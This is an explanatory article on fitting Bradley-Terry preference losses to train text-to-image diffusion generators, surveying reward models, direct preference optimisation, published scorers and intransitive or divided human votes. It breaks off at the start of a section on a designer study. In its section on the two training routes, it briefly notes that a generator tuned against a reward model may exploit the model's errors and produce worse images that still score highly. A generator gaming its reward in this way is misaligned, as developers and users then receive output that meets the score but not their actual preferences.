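# Bradley-Terry preference losses for image generators, with one score or one per criterion

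## From choices between images to a trained generator

Text-to-image generators turn a written prompt into a picture. Developers first train them on large collections of captioned images and then, in a much smaller second stage, on people's choices between pictures. The second stage usually uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of taste testing that converts choices between two things into a numerical score for each. Some developers ask people only which picture is better overall and fit one score to the answers. Others ask separately about several criteria, such as fidelity to the prompt, beauty or detail, and fit one score per criterion.

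The first stage teaches a generator to produce images like those in its training collection, which is not quite what users want. Liu, Shao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Alignment of Diffusion Models* that an image can be technically plausible and still miss an artistic nuance or part of a complicated prompt. Training on choices between images is meant to correct this mismatch.

### How a diffusion model makes an image

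Diffusion models are the dominant kind of image generator. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, describe them as two processes that run in opposite directions. The first destroys an image. A computer mixes random noise into it over many small steps, on a fixed schedule, until practically only noise remains. Nothing here needs learning, and a shortcut gives the result at any step directly:

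noisy image = a × clean image + b × noise, with a² + b² = 1

where a shrinks toward zero as the steps go on.

In the second process, a neural network turns noise back into an image. During training, the network receives a noisy image and the step number, and it estimates the added noise. The loss, called the denoising error, is the squared difference between this estimate and the true noise. This error is used later as a stand-in for how likely a generator is to make a given image. To make a new image, the generator starts from pure noise, estimates the noise, removes part of it, adds a little fresh noise and repeats. The standard version takes about 1,000 rounds. Early rounds settle the overall structure, and later rounds settle the fine detail.

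The generator also takes the prompt as input. *Alignment of Diffusion Model and Flow Matching for Text-to-Image Generation* (Ouyang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes systems in which one network turns the prompt into numbers and another compresses the image, so that noising and denoising happen on the compressed version. The paper also covers flow matching, a close relative of diffusion in which the network learns a velocity that carries noise toward an image, and uses the same preference formulas for both.

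Each run starts from different noise, so one prompt yields a different picture every time, and people can compare the results. Many paths through the long chain of steps lead to the same finished picture, so calculating the probability that a generator would produce it takes a lot of computation. This difficulty affects the design of one of the two training routes below.

### Preference pairs, and an invented example

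A preference pair consists of two images made for the same prompt and a record of which one a judge chose (the winner) over the other (the loser). Liu and colleagues call this the most common form of feedback, though some developers have people rank several images or mark a single image as good or bad. The images may come from the generator that the developers want to tune, which keeps the comparisons relevant to it, or from older and outside models, which makes them easier to collect. To save money on annotation, some developers replace human judges with a large AI model, but they risk inheriting that model's biases.

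One reason to ask people to compare images, rather than give each a mark out of ten, is that beauty in a picture has no natural scale. *Paired Comparisons* (Bradley, 1982) makes the same argument about taste, smell and colour in food research, where the method took shape. It adds that people judge more easily, and tire less, with only a few samples at a time.

The following pair is invented, and it runs through all the later steps. The prompt asks for a red bicycle against a blue door. Image A shows exactly that, and it is dull. Image B is beautiful, but the door is green. A large group of people compares the two images and answers four questions:

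| Question | Chose A | Chose B |
|---|---|---|
| Which image follows the prompt better? | 90% | 10% |
| Which is more beautiful? | 40% | 60% |
| Which has better detail? | 30% | 70% |
| Which is better overall? | 45% | 55% |

The last row shows which image people chose overall, with no criterion named. The later steps show the result that each way of combining the criteria gives for these votes. A developer who kept only the last row would know that B won narrowly, but not that nine in ten people thought A followed the prompt better.

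### The Bradley-Terry formula

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that each image has, for a given prompt, a single underlying quantity called its utility. Write u_A and u_B for the utilities of the two images. The probability that a judge chooses A is then

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(u_A - u_B)))

The function on the right is the logistic function. It equals one half when the utilities are equal, and it approaches but never reaches 1 as A's lead grows. Inverting the formula converts the percentage of votes for A into a difference in utility, which equals the natural logarithm of the odds. On prompt fidelity, 90% of people chose A, so the odds are 9 to 1 and the difference is ln 9 ≈ 2.20.

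The probability that one image beats another depends only on the difference between their utilities. Adding 5 to both leaves it unchanged, so a utility of 2.20 has meaning only relative to another utility. Bradley and Terry first wrote the formula in an equivalent form, P(A beats B) = w_A/(w_A + w_B), where w_A and w_B are positive "worths" and each utility is the logarithm of a worth. In this form it is easier to see that a 9-to-1 vote means one image has nine times the worth of the other.

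The assumption is useful because it is strong. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects arguments that lead to the formula. One of the simplest, which the statistician I. J. Good gave in 1955, starts from the rule that odds multiply. If image A beats B at 9 to 1, and B beats C at 2 to 1, then A must beat C at 18 to 1, or about 95% of the time. Good showed that this rule, together with a strength for each item, yields the Bradley-Terry formula. The assumption also greatly reduces the amount of data needed. Ten images form 45 pairs, and without any assumption each pair needs its own probability. Under the model, nine utility differences determine all 45.

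Bradley fits the model to a real taste test of four versions of one product, with 372 judgements in all. Nobody compared the third version with the fourth, but their fitted worths, 0.2294 and 0.1431, imply that the third would win about 62% of the time. For the pair with the most comparisons, 112 of 140 tasters chose the second version over the first, and the fitted model predicts about 116. A formal test of fit gave Bradley no reason to doubt the model here.

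### Where the formula came from

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the model in 1952, and Bradley traces his interest in it to testing food by taste and smell. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had proposed the same formula in the late 1920s for rating chess players, and Hamilton and colleagues describe the 1952 version as an independent rediscovery. The chess ratings now in use, which Arpad Elo devised, are closely related to the model. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed another close relative in 1927, which uses the normal curve instead of the logistic one. Thurstone's model and the Bradley-Terry model usually give very similar results when fitted to the same data, so the exact shape of the curve matters much less than the assumption that one number per item is enough.

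The 1952 paper contains a small example in which one score per item was not enough. Two tasters compared pork roasts from pigs raised on three diets, each judging every pair of diets five times. The first taster chose diet 1 in only one of its ten comparisons, while the second chose it in seven. In the pooled votes, diet 1 won 8 of its 20 comparisons, diet 2 won 12 and diet 3 won 10. The test for any difference between the diets gave a statistic of 1.07 on two degrees of freedom, far too small to be evidence of one. Fitting each taster separately gave diet 1 a worth of 0.05 for the first and 0.53 for the second, on a scale where the three worths add up to 1. Bradley attributes the effect in the data to the disagreement between the tasters.

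A near-even vote can therefore come from people who hardly care or from two groups with firm, opposite views. The 45% overall vote for the dull, accurate bicycle is ambiguous in the same way, and the formula assigns both cases the same small difference in utility.

Bradley reports from long experience with food and consumer tests that the model usually fits well. Where it failed, he often found that one or more products had a characteristic the others lacked, and he suspected that it swayed the judges whenever such a product was in the comparison. A green door where the prompt asked for a blue one might sway people comparing images in the same way. In 1969, he and Roger Davidson extended the model to tests in which people judge several attributes of each pair. Their version gives every item a separate worth for each attribute and adds a parameter for how strongly the answers on any two attributes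 are correlated. One score per criterion is thus an old idea in statistics, but the extension covered only the analysis of the answers, and training a generator on them raises further problems.

### Two routes to a tuned generator

In the taste test, each of the four products had its own worth, and dozens of people judged each one. This does not work for images, because a generator can make an endless supply of them and a utility estimated for one image would not help with the next. Developers need a function that computes a utility from the image and the prompt, and there are two established ways to get one.

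The longer route begins with a reward model, a separate network that gives each image a score for its prompt, as an estimate of its utility. Developers fit the network so that winners score above losers. They then adjust the generator to raise the scores of the images it makes. In the notation that Ouyang and colleagues and most others use, the generator maximises

average score - β × divergence from the reference model

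The reference model is a frozen copy of the generator from before tuning, and the Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far the tuned generator's distribution of images has moved from the reference model's. The constant β sets how strongly this movement is penalized. Lai and colleagues explain that with a small β, the generator concentrates on whatever scores highest, its images become less varied, and it may exploit errors in the reward model. They add that with a large β, it stays close to the reference and gains little reward.

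Liu and colleagues sort the methods for training a generator with a reward model into three families. The simplest trains the generator further on its own images, giving more weight to those that score well. Another uses reinforcement learning and treats every denoising step as a decision that contributes to the final score. The last passes the gradient of the score back into the generator, which is possible when the reward model is differentiable. This method makes better use of each image than reinforcement learning does, but it can easily over-optimise, producing worse images that still score highly.

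The shorter route skips the reward model and trains the generator directly on the preference pairs. Rafailov and colleagues introduced it for language models in 2023 as direct preference optimisation, and Wallace and colleagues adapted it to diffusion models as Diffusion-DPO. It works because the objective above has a known best solution, which makes it possible to calculate a score from the generator itself. The score measures how much more likely the tuned copy is than the reference model to make a given image. This implicit reward replaces the reward model's score in the Bradley-Terry formula. Calculating a diffusion model's likelihoods exactly takes too much computation, so the training loss uses denoising errors instead.

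Each route has advantages over the other. Liu and colleagues rate the reward-model route as needing a lot of computation and the direct route as needing a moderate amount, and they describe reinforcement learning on diffusion models as unstable and memory-intensive. The direct route depends heavily on its training pairs and does less well when they differ from what the generator will have to make. The developers of Stable Diffusion 3 nonetheless applied a direct method, Diffusion-DPO, to their large base models. The reward-model route also produces a separate network that can score new images, which the direct route does not.

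Other methods leave the generator's weights unchanged and steer it while it makes the picture. Ouyang and colleagues train a small guidance network to do this, and report results comparable to those of fine-tuned models in one-step generation with at least 60% less computation. Their method also aims for images with a high reward, so it still requires deciding what the reward should measure.

Both training routes use the same formula to relate the votes to the generator, so both assume that each image has a single utility. Suppose a developer trains only on the overall votes for the bicycle pair. With either route, a generator that fits those votes becomes somewhat more likely to make B, including its green door, relative to A than the reference model was.

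## Fit one score to the choices

Developers usually build a reward model from a network already trained to relate images to text. They add a small output layer that produces the score, then fine-tune the model on preference pairs.

### The loss, and one update in numbers

For each preference pair, the network scores the two images separately, and the margin is the winner's score minus the loser's. The Bradley-Terry formula converts the margin into a predicted probability of the choice that the judge made. Training aims to make these probabilities high across the whole collection, which amounts to making this loss small:

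loss = -log sigmoid(margin)

The sigmoid is the logistic function under its usual machine-learning name. Differentiating the loss gives

change in loss per unit of margin = -(1 - sigmoid(margin))

The size of this gradient is the probability the model gave to the choice the judge did not make. It is close to 1 when the model confidently ranks the pair wrongly and close to 0 when it confidently ranks the pair correctly, so the pairs it ranks wrongly contribute most to training.

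| Margin | Predicted probability of the judge's choice | Loss | Size of gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| -3 | 4.7% | 3.05 | 0.95 |
| -1 | 27% | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.049 | 0.047 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |

Suppose the network scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.4 in the bicycle pair, and the next judge chooses B overall. The margin is 0.4 - 1.2 = -0.8, so the model gave this choice a probability of 31%, and the loss is 1.17. The gradient has size 0.69. With a step size of 0.5, the update adds 0.345 to B's score and subtracts 0.345 from A's, which leaves B at 0.745 and A at 0.855. The margin is now -0.11, and the predicted probability of choosing B is 47%. If a second judge also chooses B, the gradient shrinks to 0.53 and the update puts B ahead by 0.42.

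The example adjusts the two scores directly. In a real network, the update changes weights that all images share, so it also changes the scores of other images with green doors or soft light. This is how the network learns to score images that nobody has compared.

Judges who choose A push the scores the other way. With 55 votes for B and 45 for A, the pushes cancel when the model gives B a 55% chance of being chosen, which happens when B's score is higher by ln(55/45) ≈ 0.20. With enough judges per pair, minimizing the loss therefore recovers the difference in utility that the Bradley-Terry model assumes.

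### What the choices leave open

As with utilities, adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the predicted choices, and the constant can differ between prompts. So a score of 8 for a picture of a bicycle and 6 for a picture of a castle is no evidence that the bicycle picture is better. Generators can still be compared by their average scores if they all get the same prompts, because the unknown constants then shift every average equally.

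The size of a gap is easier to misread. The gap that fits a set of votes is the logarithm of the odds, so it measures how consistently people choose. If one of two copies of image A has a small but obvious smudge in a corner, and 99 of 100 people choose the clean copy, the fitted gap is ln 99 ≈ 4.6. The gap between A and B, which differ in almost everything, is 0.20. A wide gap means that people agree, possibly about a trivial difference. This also causes problems when a developer adds up scores for several criteria.

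### Why margins grow, and what holds them back

Many collections hold only one judge's choice for each pair. The loss treats a single vote for B the same as a unanimous vote, which no finite gap fits exactly. The loss, log(1 + exp(-margin)), always falls as the margin grows, so there is no best margin. The margin grows more slowly over time because the gradient shrinks. With the step size from the example, repeated updates on one pair take the margin from 0 to about 6.9 after a thousand updates and about 13.8 after a million. If a developer collects 100 votes on the bicycle pair but keeps only the majority choice, training also keeps widening the gap past the 0.20 that the votes support.

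A large network can memorise its training pairs in this way and get worse at predicting new ones. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, saw their model converge quickly and then overfit. They froze some of its layers, which left the model less room to memorise, and chose the learning rate and batch size by accuracy on held-out pairs. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, trained for 4,000 steps of 128 pairs each, which is less than one pass through their 583,747 examples. They checked held-out accuracy every 100 steps and kept the best version.

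Penalizing large margins directly also works. Adding 0.005 × margin² to the loss makes the margin on a single unanimous pair settle at about 3.4. *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a different loss for one of its models, max(0, m - margin), where the developer sets m in advance. The gradient is zero once the winner leads by m, but the margin no longer corresponds to a probability.

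If several people judged each pair, a developer can train on the share of votes instead of a single winner. This is a soft label. Let q be the share that chose B, and let the gap be B's score minus A's:

loss = -q × log sigmoid(gap) - (1 - q) × log sigmoid(-gap)

The gradient is now sigmoid(gap) - q, which is zero when the prediction matches the vote. For the bicycle pair, that happens at a gap of 0.20, and any larger gap increases the loss. Small panels are still a problem because no finite gap minimizes the loss when all nine votes agree. A common remedy is to add one imaginary vote to each side, which turns 9 to 0 into 10 to 1 and gives a gap of 2.3.

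Ties are a special case with q = 0.5. Kirstain and colleagues' users could declare a tie, and the loss then pulls the two scores together, with a pull of size 0.38 at a gap of 2. In a pilot, users agreed with each other more and were more engaged when they saw two images and could declare a tie than when they had to choose between two or four images. Xu and colleagues, by contrast, did not train on tied pairs.

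Kirstain and colleagues also used a learned temperature, T. Their network turns the prompt and the image into two lists of numbers, multiplies them entry by entry, adds up the products and multiplies the sum by T. They started from CLIP, an image-text network whose two lists are vectors of length one, so the sum lies between -1 and 1 and no margin can exceed 2T. If T is 100, a difference of 0.01 between two sums gives a margin of 1, or a predicted 73% chance that the higher-scoring image is chosen. Learning T fits the overall spread of the scores to how consistent the choices are. Training can also raise T, so the temperature alone does not stop margins from growing, but a developer can limit the spread by capping T or refitting it on held-out pairs.

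### The scorers of 2023

ImageReward was the first of three widely used scorers from that year. Xu and colleagues took real users' prompts and asked trained annotators to rate the images for fidelity to the prompt, image quality and harmlessness. The annotators then ranked the four to nine images for each prompt from best to worst, following written guidance for cases where the criteria conflicted. Splitting the rankings into pairs gave 136,892 comparisons on 8,878 prompts. The trained model picked the winner in 65.1% of test pairs, against 54.8% for CLIP without preference training. Annotators agreed with each other 65.3% of the time, so the model predicted an annotator's choice about as well as another annotator did. Increasing the training set from 1,000 prompts to 8,000 raised accuracy only from 63.1% to 65.1%.

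Pick-a-Pic collected choices from people making pictures for themselves in a web application. They wrote a prompt and chose between two images, and a new image then replaced the one they rejected. PickScore, the scorer trained on these choices, reached 70.5% on 500 test examples. Random guessing scored 56.8%, because the measure gives half a point when either the user or the model, but not both, declares a tie. Human experts, who were friends and colleagues of the researchers, reached 68.0%. Kirstain and colleagues call PickScore's result superhuman, but point out that the experts did not know what the user had in mind when writing the prompt. They also noticed that PickScore often chose the more attractive image where CLIP chose the more faithful one, a tendency that would favour image B.

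*Human Preference Score v2* (2023) enlarged the data to 798,090 choices and drew prompts and images from more varied sources to reduce bias. Its scorer, HPSv2, is again a version of CLIP tuned on those choices.

All three scorers start from CLIP or BLIP, a similar network. Both networks were trained to match pictures with captions, so Ba and colleagues argue that an image with rich detail that the prompt does not mention can score below a plain one. They had a language model expand users' prompts and generated more elaborate images from the results. ImageReward scored the elaborate image above the image users had rejected in an ordinary pair only 69% of the time, HPSv2 80% and PickScore 87%. Their own model reached 100%, but they had labelled the elaborate images best by construction, so a scorer could reach 100% by recognising which process made the image. On ordinary pairs, their model's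 accuracy was 66%, below PickScore's 75%.

### HPSv3: more data, a larger network, a loss with uncertainty

In *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) responded to the same weaknesses with a new dataset, HPDv3, and a new scorer. The dataset has 1.08 million images and 1.17 million comparisons. It includes images from 16 generators, ranging from early models to recent ones such as FLUX, and 57,759 high-quality photographs that serve as an upper bound on quality. A vision-language model (a network that takes both images and text as input) described each photograph, and the generators made images from the descriptions. A further 331,955 images came from users of the commercial generator Midjourney, and those users' selections served as the labels.

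Between 9 and 19 people judged each pair in the rest of the data. To qualify, annotators had to agree with a panel of professional artists on at least 16 of 20 test pairs. They were told to make an overall choice that considered detail, artistry and beauty, not just how well the image matched the prompt. Average agreement was 76.5%, compared with 59.9% for the HPSv2 data.

Ma and colleagues trained only on annotated pairs with a confidence above 95%. This confidence can differ from the raw share of votes. In one of their examples, eight of nine annotators agreed and the pair received 0.98. A soft label based on the vote share would set the target gap for that pair at ln 8 ≈ 2.1. HPSv3 uses only the winner, so training pushes the gap wider without limit. The filter also removes most of the pairs that closely divided annotators, such as the bicycle pair, and a network could learn from these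 that people sometimes disagree. The final training mix had about 1.5 million pairs, including 350,000 from Pick-a-Pic and 120,000 from ImageReward.

The new loss addresses labels that are wrong or doubtful. For each image, the network outputs the mean and standard deviation of a bell curve of possible scores, instead of a single score. The predicted probability that the first image beats the second is the average of sigmoid(score 1 - score 2) over both curves, and the loss is again the negative logarithm of the probability of the recorded choice.

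Suppose the winner's mean is 3 above the loser's. With no uncertainty, the predicted probability is 95%. If both standard deviations are 2, it falls to about 81%. If the label is wrong and the recorded winner's mean is 3 below the loser's, the ordinary loss is 3.05 and the loss with uncertainty is about 1.7, so the mistake distorts the scores less when uncertainty is included. The method does not limit the margin on pairs that the network already ranks correctly, because the loss keeps falling as the means move apart and the standard deviations shrink.

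The published scores do spread widely. On a benchmark of 12,000 prompts, the average score runs from -0.24 for Stable Diffusion 2 to 10.55 for Kolors, a much newer generator. Under the plain formula, that gap means odds of about 49,000 to 1 that a person would prefer the Kolors image. Including the predicted standard deviations would lower the odds, but a panel of 19 people could not establish odds anywhere near 49,000 to 1. The order of the two generators is hardly in doubt, but the size of the gap adds little information beyond that.

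Ma and colleagues compared the scorers on four sets of test pairs:

| Scorer | ImageReward pairs | Pick-a-Pic pairs | HPSv2 pairs | HPSv3 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, no preference training | 57.1% | 60.8% | 65.1% | 48.6% |
| ImageReward | 65.1% | 61.1% | 74.0% | 58.6% |
| PickScore | 61.6% | 70.5% | 79.8% | 65.6% |
| HPSv2 | 65.7% | 63.8% | 83.3% | 65.3% |
| HPSv3 | 66.8% | 72.8% | 85.4% | 76.9% |

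HPSv3 leads in every column here, but its lead is large only on its own kind of data. It starts from Qwen2-VL-7B, a vision-language model with seven billion parameters. When Ma and colleagues replaced this model with CLIP and kept the training conditions, accuracy on the HPSv3 pairs fell from 76.9% to 63.5%. When they kept the large network but trained it on Pick-a-Pic alone, it scored 70.6% on the Pick-a-Pic test, practically the same as PickScore. Neither the large network nor the new data therefore helped much without the other. The uncertainty loss mattered much less, adding 2.2 points over the ordinary loss on Pick-a-Pic and between 0.1 and 0.7 points elsewhere. Ma and colleagues do not report how much these figures vary between training runs.

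HPSv3 also ranks whole generators well, because errors on single images average out. Its ranking correlated at 0.94 with the human ranking, compared with 0.87 for HPSv2 and 0.30 for CLIP.

### Scoring one image, or comparing two

The scorers so far can take one image at a time because the Bradley-Terry model assumes that each image has one utility. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* that this means the two images do not interact. The assumption could fail, for example, if an unusual characteristic sways the judges whenever it appears in a comparison, as Bradley suspected.

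The alternative is a network that takes both images together. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *DT2IT-MRM*, give their network the prompt, both images and a request to compare them, and have it score two possible verdicts, "Image 1 is better than Image 2" and the reverse. The loss is

-log sigmoid(score of the correct verdict - score of the wrong verdict)

This is still the Bradley-Terry loss, but it now applies to scores for sentences. The network can compare the two images before it scores a verdict. It may also favour whichever image comes first, so Zhang and colleagues shuffle the order during training. They present the method as a more effective way to use image preference data. However, their reward model is meant for judging written answers about images, and the three main benchmarks they report test that task. Their results do not establish that comparing two images gives better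 scores for image generators.

A model that compares images in pairs is also awkward to use. To pick the best of 50 images, a single-image scorer runs 50 times, while comparing every pair takes 1,225 runs and may produce a cycle with no overall winner. A method that raises the score of each new image needs a score for that image alone. Su and colleagues add that such a score is absolute, so a developer can set a threshold for acceptable images. Ordinary preference pairs do not guarantee an absolute score, because adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt would leave the predicted preferences unchanged.

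Su and colleagues tested every model by scoring one image at a time, so their experiments do not show which design is more accurate. One of the models, UnifiedReward-Think, was trained only to compare two images. Its accuracy on ImageReward's test pairs was 53.6% when it scored each image separately, below even CLIP's, but this is weak evidence of how well it compares two images directly.

### What a scorer can miss about the prompt

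Su and colleagues mainly tested whether single-image scorers can recognise what is in the picture. The two images in an ordinary pair differ in style, defects and accuracy at once, so a scorer can do well by giving attractive pictures higher scores. To remove this shortcut, they kept the image fixed and offered two prompts, one right and one wrong. For the bicycle, the choice might be between "a red bicycle against a blue door" and "a blue bicycle against a red door". The tests covered combinations of objects and attributes, positions, and counting. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

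| Model | Choosing between images | Choosing between prompts |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 61.6% | 63.8% |
| HPSv2 | 65.7% | 66.3% |
| ImageReward | 65.1% | 68.5% |
| HPSv3 | 66.8% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3-2B, no preference training | 55.3% | 85.4% |
| Qwen3-2B, ordinary pairs only | 66.3% | 78.4% |
| Qwen3-2B, ordinary pairs and CrossPairs | 66.3% | 85.3% |

On one test of position, PickScore's accuracy was 50.6%, no better than guessing. HPSv3 did better overall, but Su and colleagues found that the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B reached 89.4% without preference training. They conclude that preference training had erased much of HPSv3's ability. However, the two models may differ in more than preference training, because Su and colleagues name Qwen2.5-VL-7B as HPSv3's starting point, while Ma and colleagues name the earlier Qwen2-VL-7B. Su and colleagues' own training runs provide better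 evidence because they keep the starting network fixed. Training Qwen3-2B on ImageReward's pairs raised its accuracy on images by 11 points and lowered its accuracy on prompts by 7. A second network, SmolVLM2, also lost about 7 points on prompts.

Changing fewer of the network's weights barely reduced the loss of understanding, and averaging the tuned weights with the original ones did not help. Another attempt dropped the separate output layer and scored each image by the probability that the network answers "Yes" when asked whether the image fits the prompt. This preserved most of the understanding but lowered accuracy on images by 2 points. The narrow range of the scores probably contributed to the drop. A probability lies between 0 and 1, so the margin between two scores cannot exceed 1, and the model can never predict a choice with more than 73% confidence.

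Changing the data while keeping the same loss worked. Su and colleagues turned existing collections of questions about images into 37,444 pairs, each with one image and two prompts, which they call CrossPairs, and mixed them with 119,765 ordinary pairs. Each score can be split into a part that depends only on the image, such as its general beauty, and a remainder that depends on how well the image fits the prompt. Both sides of a CrossPair share the same image, so the first part cancels and only the fit can reduce the loss. CrossPairs also compare scores across prompts, which ordinary pairs never do, and so restrict the constants that the loss on ordinary pairs leaves free.

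CrossPairs also improved results on generated images. It raised accuracy from 62.4% to 68.0% on a separate benchmark where people had marked which of two images better fits the prompt. Su and colleagues then used each scorer to choose the best of 50 images from a small, fast generator, and tested the chosen images with GenEval, an automated test of objects, colours, positions and counts. The images their scorer chose passed 64.5% of the time, compared with 62.4% for those HPSv3 chose. With only four images to choose from, the difference was within the noise.

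A much larger difference appeared when they trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to raise the scores. With the scorer trained only on ordinary pairs, the generator's GenEval accuracy fell from about 46% to 39%. With the scorer also trained on CrossPairs, it rose to 61.5%. Both versions of the generator got the same automated beauty score. The two scorers were equally accurate on ImageReward's test pairs, at 66.3%, so accuracy at predicting choices was a poor guide to how each scorer would affect the generator's training.

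CrossPairs can help a scorer detect the green door in image B, but they can't determine how much the door should matter relative to B's beauty, because beauty cancels out of every such pair. In a single score, that relative weight still comes from the overall choices, which favored B by 55 to 45 in the bicycle example.

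## Test whether one utility explains the choices

Votes on a single pair of images cannot contradict the Bradley-Terry model, because every split of the votes fits some difference in utility. A test needs at least three images for the same prompt, so that the votes on two pairs predict the split on the third pair.

### What a single utility implies

If 80% of people choose image X over image Y and 80% choose Y over image Z, then by Good's rule X must beat Z at odds of 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, or 94% of the time. In utilities, X leads Y by ln 4 ≈ 1.39 and Y leads Z by the same amount, so X leads Z by 2.77.

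Now suppose that only 80% choose X over Z. The images still have a clear order, but no set of three utilities reproduces the vote shares. The fitted model instead predicts 73% for each of the first two pairs and 87% for the third.

Data can also meet weaker conditions without fitting the Bradley-Terry model exactly. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012), a review of the statistical methods, starts with weak stochastic transitivity, which requires that if X beats Y and Y beats Z at least half the time, then X beats Z at least half the time. The strong form requires X to beat Z at least as often as the higher of the other two win rates. If X beats Y, Y beats Z and X beats Z in 80% of votes each, the data meet both conditions but don't fit Bradley-Terry.

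The sum of the log-odds around the loop from X to Y to Z and back to X measures the size of the failure. Under a single utility the sum is zero, but here it is 1.39. Singh and Davidov (2024), in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, split preferences into a transitive part, which comes from one merit per item, and a cyclic part. The cyclic part here is 0.46 on each step of the loop, a third of the sum, which is too small to reverse any majority.

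A larger cyclic part can produce a Condorcet cycle, in which most people choose X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. No score can match these majorities, because X would have to score above itself. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that if a set of options has no cycle and no exact ties, some score agrees with every majority, though it may still give the wrong percentages. They also prove that every longer cycle contains a cycle of three, so checking triples is enough.

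Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to a perfect cycle of three images gives them all the same score. In such a cycle, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with the same share of the votes, p. When judges compare all pairs equally often and each image has its own free score, the loss is smallest where each image's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. Each image wins p of its comparisons with one rival and 1 - p with the other, so its actual average is 50%, and only equal scores predict that for all three. The model then predicts 50% for every pair, even if the votes on each pair were unanimous, and training a generator on these scores doesn't favour any of the three images.

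### Consistent raters, inconsistent totals

One person's choices can form a cycle if they judge different pairs by different aspects of the images, as the 2012 review notes. A group's choices can form one even when each member is consistent. Liu, Long and colleagues give the classic example: a third of the people rank the options X, Y, Z, a third Y, Z, X, and a third Z, X, Y. Two thirds then prefer X to Y, two thirds Y to Z, and two thirds Z to X. Voting across criteria can create the same kind of cycle, which matters when a developer merges several criteria into one training label.

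Loops appear in real votes. Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair (2026), in *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback*, examined votes on a vision task from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two models. Gemini 2.0 Flash beat Gemini 1.5 Pro, which beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which beat Gemini 2.0 Flash. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro Exp, beat all the others, so the loop did not prevent an overall winner. These are models' win rates over many prompts, so they are only indirect evidence about three pictures made for one prompt.

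Disagreement can also distort a score without producing a cycle. Suppose that X shows what the prompt asks for and Y is prettier, much like images A and B. For 30% of raters accuracy matters a great deal, and the utility of X is 4 higher than that of Y. For the other 70%, it is 1 lower. Every rater follows the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. The first group chooses X 98.2% of the time and the second group 26.9%, so the pooled share for X is

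0.3 × 0.982 + 0.7 × 0.269 = 0.483

A single score fitted to these votes puts Y ahead by 0.07, but mean utility favours X by 0.3 × 4 - 0.7 × 1 = 0.5. The order reverses because the logistic function flattens at large differences. A difference of 4 already wins X nearly all of the first group's votes, so stronger preferences in that group could add very few.

Detecting the problem requires a third image, Z, in addition to X and Y. If Y differs from Z in the same way as X differs from Y, for both groups, then Y's vote share against Z is also 48.3%. A single utility then predicts a 46.6% share for X against Z, but the actual share is 38.3%.

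Collecting more votes on X and Y does not recover the mean utility either, because a population in which everyone leans toward Y by 0.07 gives the same 48.3%. More generally, populations with identical choice probabilities can differ in which option has the higher average utility, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of work that treats preference training as a form of voting.

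### Hidden context and the Borda count

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input "hidden context". Examples include the rater's identity and the criterion the rater had in mind, which an overall choice between two images doesn't record. They prove that when the Bradley-Terry loss is fitted to such data, with unlimited votes spread evenly over all pairs, the scores rank the options by Borda count, the average probability that an option beats the others.

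As with the perfect cycle, the proof uses the fact that each option's predicted average win rate equals its actual one at the minimum of the loss. The predicted rate rises with the option's score, so an option with a higher actual win rate must have a higher score. Halpern and colleagues trace this equality back to Zermelo.

The Borda count is a voting rule that can be computed by counting the pairwise comparisons each option wins, and it can score one option highest even when a majority likes another best. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which two people rank red first, then green, then blue, and three people rank blue first, then red, then green. Red wins 7 comparisons, blue wins 6 and green wins 2.

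Red ranks above blue only because green is included; without green, blue wins 3 to 2. If a developer draws both options in each comparison at random from the same pool, red overtakes blue as soon as green makes up more than a fifth of the pool. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives a similar case for direct preference optimisation, which doesn't use a reward model: raising one response's share of the data from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two. According to the paper, the effect is not due to having too few votes. For image generators, if raters differ, the choice of older or outside models that supply the losing images can therefore affect how the better images rank.

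Near-duplicates have the same effect, because several copies of one picture count as several opponents. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to images that resemble many others, though a developer must first decide how to measure similarity. Replacing the votes on each pair with the majority choice before training changes the voting rule. With enough data, the loss then ranks options by how many majority contests they win, which puts blue first in the colour example.

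These results assume that each option has its own free score, but a network scores all images with the same weights. Halpern and colleagues prove that when scores are weighted sums of fixed features, the fitted score can rank two options in the opposite order to the one every rater chose. The proof does not show that such cases are common.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, even when people disagree, the fitted order matches the order of mean utilities if people's deviations from the mean have the same distribution for every option, are independent across options, and meet a mild condition on the distribution's shape. The 30/70 example violates the same-distribution condition because a minority feels strongly about one particular image. Mean utility is also a debatable target. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that serving the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous,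 and the Borda count gives those preferences less weight than mean utility does.

### Ten designers and nine criteria

*TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test on generated images. Ten professional designers, in two panels of five, compared posters, logos, social media graphics and other designs. The designs came from four generators released between December 2025 and February 2026: FLUX.2 max, GPT Image 1.5, Nano Banana 2 and Seedream 5.0 Lite.

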